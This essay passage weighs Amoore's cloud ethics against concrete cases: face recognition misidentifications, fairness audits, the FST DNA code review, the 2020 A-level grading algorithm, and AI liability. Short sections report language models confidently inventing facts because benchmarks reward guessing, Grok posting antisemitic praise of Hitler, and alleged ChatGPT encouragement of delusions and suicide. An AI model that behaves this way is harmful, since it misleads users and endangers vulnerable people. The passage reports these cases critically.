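Both rates are low, but false matches add up in a large search. If police compared a photograph of a young man born in Ghana with photographs of 10,000 others born there, they should expect six or seven false matches at that rate. The same search among men born in Poland would produce fewer than one on average. This calculation treats the search as 10,000 separate comparisons, but NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that not every system works that way. When NIST published an earlier study of these differences in 2019, it pointed out that a false match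 in such a search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny, whereas someone whose phone fails to recognise them can usually just try again.

NIST also describes causes that people can act on. False matches can become more common for a group when the training images include too few of its members. Failures to match two photographs of the same person depend more on the quality of the pictures, for example when a photographer underexposes dark skin or doesn't adjust the camera for a very tall person. More varied training data could reduce false matches, and better lighting could reduce missed ones.

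Some harms are avoidable without changing the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 after face recognition identified the wrong person. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police detained her for 11 hours over a carjacking after a wrong match. Police could have ruled her out by watching the surveillance footage, which showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

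### Whether fairness tests ask the right question

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, is much less impressed by a decade of this work. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) calls the fairness movement "only minimally effective at preventing harms" from automated decisions. He bases this judgment on his knowledge of the field and its best-known cases, not on a systematic count, but he once belonged to the movement and had good reason to hope for a better result.

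Narayanan's reason differs from Amoore's claim that models need bias. He argues that a test of the model alone leaves out most of what can make a decision unjust. Companies that sell hiring software often advertise that it has passed a bias audit, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent researchers check whether its product can predict who will do a job well. Journalists who tested one video-interview program found that it gave the same applicant a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Even a program that wasted applicants' time by scoring them at random could pass a test for differences between groups.

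Narayanan also asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial difference. Judges could still have jailed people before trial for crimes they might commit in future. He cites a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending different lengths of time in jail. People thought even short jail stays were so bad that the researchers concluded no existing tool could identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention. Equalising COMPAS's false positive rates would not answer that objection.

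In other cases Narayanan blames the lack of a proper appeal, as when Dutch authorities used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud. The scandal led the government to resign in 2021. Some disputes are political. In 2016 journalists found that white residents of the areas they studied were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen neighbourhoods by cost and efficiency. He thinks voters and public debate, not a formula, should settle how far a company must make up for the history behind such a pattern.

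Narayanan lists a few cases that ended reasonably well, including Amazon's decision to scrap its hiring tool. Lei and Moya Rosado use the same decision to show how little repair achieves. He counts it as a success because he asks whether applicants still face the program, whereas they ask whether Amazon changed how it thinks about hiring. His evidence is strong against repairing only the model, but it gives much less support to the claim that people cannot repair the procedures around it.

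### False statements by language models

Language models make another kind of error, the confident false statement known as a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

The paper traces such answers to two stages of training. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It can learn spelling, which follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. Kalai and colleagues prove that producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Roughly, a pretrained model's rate of false statements will be at least twice its error rate at sorting statements into true and false.

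They calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear only once indicates how many others the text has missed altogether. The estimate holds even if every sentence in the training text is true, so correcting the data would not solve the problem. This is close to Amoore's argument, since the false dates come from the same learning that lets the model write fluent sentences.

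But Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for these pretrained models. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent a birthday. Developers train their models further after pretraining and could teach them to admit ignorance more often, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

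They propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer and deducting points for wrong answers. If the required confidence is 90%, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and a higher one would leave more questions unanswered. But people wrote the scoring rule that causes this part of the problem, and they can change it.

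A chatbot's offensive posts can also have a specific cause. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, much as Tay had nine years earlier. Within days xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code that supplied Grok's instructions. For 16 hours, Grok had run on old instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. The company said the problem was independent of the underlying language model and that it had removed the old code.

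If that account is correct, xAI found and removed a faulty piece of code, the kind of repair Amoore teaches her readers to distrust. But the account comes from the company, which had good reason to blame a few lines of code instead of its main product. It also doesn't fully explain the posts, because an instruction to be blunt doesn't contain any praise of Hitler. Grok could respond to the instruction with such praise only because it had learned from its training text how people write it, and removing the instruction did not remove what it had learned. The change could still stop such posts from reaching people on X, even if a different instruction might bring them back.

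## Who answers for the harm, and what should people do?

xAI blamed Grok's praise of Hitler on some old code. That explanation suggested the usual way to work out who is responsible, which is to find the faulty lines and then ask who wrote them. Amoore thinks this search fails for learned models, because no one person wrote what they do.

She makes the argument about a bill that James Vacca, a New York City councillor, proposed in 2017. It would have made city agencies publish the source code of the algorithms they used for decisions. In a passage McElroy quotes, Amoore objects that the writing of an algorithm "substantially exceeds that source code". A policing model also depends on years of officers' records, the people who labelled them, and engineers who adjusted the model later. In *Doubtful Algorithms*, Amoore similarly argues that no identifiable person decides how many false alarms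 are acceptable in border control, because designers, border officers, training data and the model all shape that threshold. That may well describe how the threshold is set, but some official still approves the system before anyone uses it.

### What a code review found in the Johnson case

Amoore's legal example is *United States v. Kevin Johnson*. Police found two guns in the Bronx apartment of Johnson's ex-girlfriend, where he sometimes stayed. Both carried a mixture of several people's DNA, which New York's crime lab analysed with its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). The results pointed to Johnson. In 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni was the first judge to make the lab show the code to the defence. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab’s Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that the defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, wrote that the program's correctness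 "should be seriously questioned". The lab called the criticisms stylistic. The dispute never went before a jury because Johnson pleaded guilty to illegal gun possession.

For Amoore, the case shows that nobody can settle the matter by going back to the source code as an origin. Later events weaken this reading, because Caproni unsealed the code in 2017 and Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, tested a function in it that discarded evidence without telling the user.

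FST calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA findings if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by their probability if he did not. The ratio was 156 for one of Johnson's guns and 66 million for the other. A ratio below 1 counts in the suspect's favour. The program calculates a ratio for each of 15 places on the DNA and multiplies them. If the first 14 multiply to 500 and the last is 0.1, the result is 50, which the lab would describe as "moderate" support for the prosecution. If the program drops the last place, the result is 500, or "strong" support.

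The hidden function dropped a place whenever the frequencies of the DNA variants found there added up to at least 97% in any of four reference populations. It did so in 104 of the 439 mixtures from the lab's validation study, and it skewed results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample. Matthews and colleagues describe a sloppy fix, which the lab made in 2011 without telling the state commission that had approved the program. They found no sign that the lab meant to harm defendants. Adams and two people from defence organisations co-wrote the paper, but ProPublica published the code, so others can repeat the test.

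The review therefore found a significant fault that could be traced to a particular office. Amoore is still right that reading the code was not enough. Matthews and colleagues had to run the program with and without the function to measure its effect, and they used laboratory mixtures, so their tests did not show whether Johnson's own figures were too high. In a New Jersey brief, the prosecutor Stephanie Davis Elson argued that testing had exposed FST's problems and code review had not. Courts have also differed over the program. Second Circuit Criminal Law Blog's *Second Circuit OKs Use of Now-Defunct DNA Testing Method* describes a robbery case in which a federal appeals court accepted FST evidence, after government experts had put its false positive rate at 0.03%.

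FST is also an easy case for code review because programmers wrote its steps by hand. A neural network that treated some defendants unfairly would contain no separate function that an expert could find and switch off.

### What Amoore would ask for instead

Since Amoore doesn't expect a full explanation from anyone, she wants partial accounts from many people. Her model is the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the rocket seals warned NASA not to fly below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Seals had leaked on warmer days too, so NASA's managers set the temperature data aside and launched at 28°F. NASA put the chance of losing a mission at 1 in 100,000. Feynman asked engineers to write their own estimates on slips of paper.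 As Amoore tells it, those who knew the seals wrote 1 in 25, and those who knew the engines wrote 1 in 200.

NASA had been reassured by 24 earlier flights without such a failure. But if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of failing, 24 safe flights would still happen about 38% of the time (0.96²⁴), so the record was no evidence for a failure rate anywhere near 1 in 100,000.

Amoore says Feynman wanted to dramatise how incalculable the risk was, not to correct NASA's figure. It seems more natural to see the slips as a correction. NASA lost two of its 135 shuttle missions, about 1 in 68, which is far closer to the engineers' estimates than to the official one. The slips also made it easier to say who was responsible, since they showed that managers had ignored what their own specialists believed. So partial accounts can help people assign blame, which is a better result for Amoore's method than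 she claims. She doubts, though, that the method would transfer easily to machine learning, where a model may absorb its errors and another model may act on its output.

Amoore also wants people to examine the points where somebody discarded an alternative. *For cloud ethics*, by Lei and Moya Rosado, highlights her phrase "traces of rejected alternatives". For a visa model, this could mean recording the thresholds the team tried, the features it left out, and the applicants who would have got a visa under a different setting. An appeal tribunal could use these records.

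Her proposal to make the weights themselves a political matter is harder to carry out. Jeffery calls it perhaps her most ambitious and controversial point. Scientists had cautioned against it because even a model's creators don't know exactly how its weights work. Amoore answers that this is why the weights matter politically, and that they should feel as heavy as their consequences. But a parliament could debate the three weights in the spam filter, not hundreds of millions of them. It could debate what the engineers were told to aim for. Amoore (2022), in *Machine learning political orders*, comes close to saying this when she describes governments that start from a target, such as a cap on immigration, and have a model's settings chosen to meet it. A minister who chooses the target has settled the main question before anyone argues about a weight.

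Finally, Amoore wants people to refuse some uses, especially those that infer a person's future from data about others. She doesn't think a company's withdrawal is enough. When Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition, she asked which other kinds of recognition would spread behind this appearance of accountability. McElroy gives a better example of refusal, the tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, who stopped their landlord from installing a face recognition system. McElroy mentions them partly to criticise cloud ethics, because the tenants won by organising and didn't need it.

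### Whether this lets anyone off

In the forum that Dwyer and O'Grady edited, Gilbert asks whether Amoore's approach "seems to shy away" from holding anyone to account for what algorithms do. She is thinking of armies, which invest in algorithms partly for what Amoore calls their excess, meaning their capacity to produce things nobody anticipated. Telling a general that a system is partial and unpredictable will therefore not make the army give it up.

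Amoore takes the question of accountability very seriously, but her answer is again to ask for partial accounts. On military uses, she asks how anyone can separate good algorithms from bad ones when the algorithms help set the standard of what is normal. She thinks Google employees were right to protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon image-recognition programme, but object recognition kept developing elsewhere. She cites Dex-Net, which Google and the US Department of Defense both funded and which appears merely to recognise three-dimensional objects more accurately. Such continued development is a good reason to expect little from a ban on one project. But Amoore doesn't answer Gilbert's point here about why armies want these systems, or offer a way to hold an army to account after an attack.

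Thornton thinks any discussion of ethics should start with the companies that own the systems and the value they extract. Thornton says capital has filled the space where Amoore finds no author. Amoore agrees that she does not look mainly to big technology companies for accountability. She considers the situation more serious because the habit of sorting people by their attributes extends far beyond those companies. She may be right, but a regulator can fine a company or order it to stop, which it cannot do to a habit. In her reply, Amoore gives no reason not to start with the companies, as Thornton asks, and worry about the wider habit as well.

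Lei and Moya Rosado admit that their approach gives organisations nothing clear to do. They also notice that if decisions belong to a collective of people and machines, it becomes harder to accuse managers of exploiting a biased tool, the accusation they had made against Amazon's managers. They do suggest that scientists and managers publish critical reports of how an algorithm malfunctions at each stage of its use, which is practical but amounts to more transparency.

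Jeffery, however, counts the lack of policy advice among the book's greatest merits, because it forces readers to think through the complexity themselves. Readers of philosophy can reasonably want that, but a manager deciding whether to switch a system off needs more, and so does a person the system has turned down. A later forum in the journal *Political Geography* also appears friendly, at least in the extracts that Duke University Press uses to promote the book. Gillian Rose calls Amoore's argument about the provisionality of AI "exceptionally necessary", and Sam Kinsley praises her as an example of ethical research.

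### Liability without a single author

Even if no single person determines what a model does, somebody can still be held responsible for it, as courts already do with ordinary products. When a bottle explodes in a customer's hand, the customer can often sue the manufacturer without showing which worker made the mistake. A European Union directive that covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 applies this kind of liability to software, including AI.

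Users can be liable as well. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in England ruled against South Wales Police, whose face recognition cameras had scanned Edward Bridges while he was Christmas shopping and again at a protest. It did so partly because the force had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept its training data confidential, but the judges did not accept this as an excuse. They did not need to know who had written the software to hold the police responsible for using it unexamined. Amoore discusses the case in *Machine learning political orders* and complains that even after such a ruling the designers can adjust a threshold and carry on.

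The suit that eight US state attorneys general brought against OpenAI in October 2026 also doesn't depend on finding an author for ChatGPT's answers. Tech Policy Press (October 2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, reports their allegation that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The states also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI points to what it calls "industry-leading age-specific protections", and the states have yet to prove their case. Their main allegation concerns what OpenAI told the public and how its product behaved, so they don't have to trace a dangerous answer to one engineer or one sentence in the training text.

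So an algorithm can have many authors and someone can still be accountable for it. Amoore may not mean to deny this, since she claims in the forum that algorithms cannot be accountable, which leaves companies and police forces as accountable as they were before. Jeffery's summary, that no individual human can be responsible for a given algorithm's effects, is easier to mistake for an excuse.

Amoore could fairly reply that liability comes late and misses many harms. Someone must first know that a system has harmed them, and the New York lab used FST in about 1,350 cases before it phased the program out. Courts can also compensate an injury more easily than a lost possibility. If a model ranks an applicant slightly too low, she may never be able to prove what she would otherwise have done.

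### England's A-level grades in 2020

Students in England had that kind of complaint in August 2020. The pandemic had stopped their A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. The regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set the grades instead. Teachers sent in a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. According to UnHerd (2020), the model gave a class the range of grades its school had achieved in the subject over the previous three years, with some adjustment if the class had done better or worse in earlier exams.

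Leaving the adjustment aside, suppose 10% of a school's recent chemistry students got an A, 30% a B and the rest a C. In a class of 20, the top two students in the ranking would get an A, the next six a B and the other twelve a C. If the teachers had given five students an A, three of them would lose it. The best student could not get an A*, because nobody at the school had got one recently. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which helped private schools because they have more classes of that size.

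The results came out on 13 August. Elbanna and Engesmo (2020) report in *A-level results* that nearly 40% of grades were lower than the teachers' assessments. Students marched against the algorithm, and by 17 August the government had scrapped it and gone back to the teachers' grades. James Meadway (2020), writing for Novara Media, notes that Scotland had reversed its policy first and that Wales and Northern Ireland also reversed theirs.

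The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm", a phrase that New Statesman's *The lesson to learn from exams failure* (2020) repeats. Amoore objects to this language of aberration, and here she is right, because the algorithm kept each school close to its past results, as Ofqual had intended. Ofqual had also checked that grades by gender, ethnicity and deprivation would look much as they had in recent years. A system could pass that test and still give a gifted student at a weak school the wrong grade. Luckin (2020), in *Don't blame an algorithm*, drew the simpler conclusion that people should blame those behind it. That seems fair, because Ofqual's staff chose the formula themselves rather than using one learned by a neural network.

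Amoore wrote about the protests in the *Guardian* on 19 August. In her reply to the forum, she cites that article to illustrate the kind of resistance she has in mind, which locates the harm "beyond bias or source code", in the inference of a person's future. The students' complaint fits this well, since a grade is supposed to reward a student's own work and many had been marked down because of how earlier students at their school had performed.

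Refusing the algorithm also worked better than repairing it would have, at least for these students. Ofqual could have changed the formula, but no formula could show how each student would have done in the exam. The government still had to replace the algorithm with something, and it used teachers' grades. These raised the share of A and A* from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, and Dazed pointed to studies in which teachers underestimated Black students. Some students had already missed their university places by the time the government changed its mind.

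The protest had advantages that other protests may lack. Students all got their results on the same day and could compare them with what their teachers expected. Ofqual had published its method, so they knew what to object to, and a complete set of replacement grades was ready. Prospect's *The A-Level disaster is an unnerving sign of things to come* (2020) warned that many other discriminatory systems remain hidden. One was the Home Office's tool for sorting visa applicants by risk, which used nationality as an input. The Home Office dropped it that same month, after the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants sued. Amoore argues that removing nationality would not have been enough, because a model could use travel history and family ties to rate the same people as risky. That is a strong argument for refusing such a tool altogether. But applicants could hardly refuse a tool they had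 never heard of, so refusal depends on some of the disclosure that Amoore finds insufficient.
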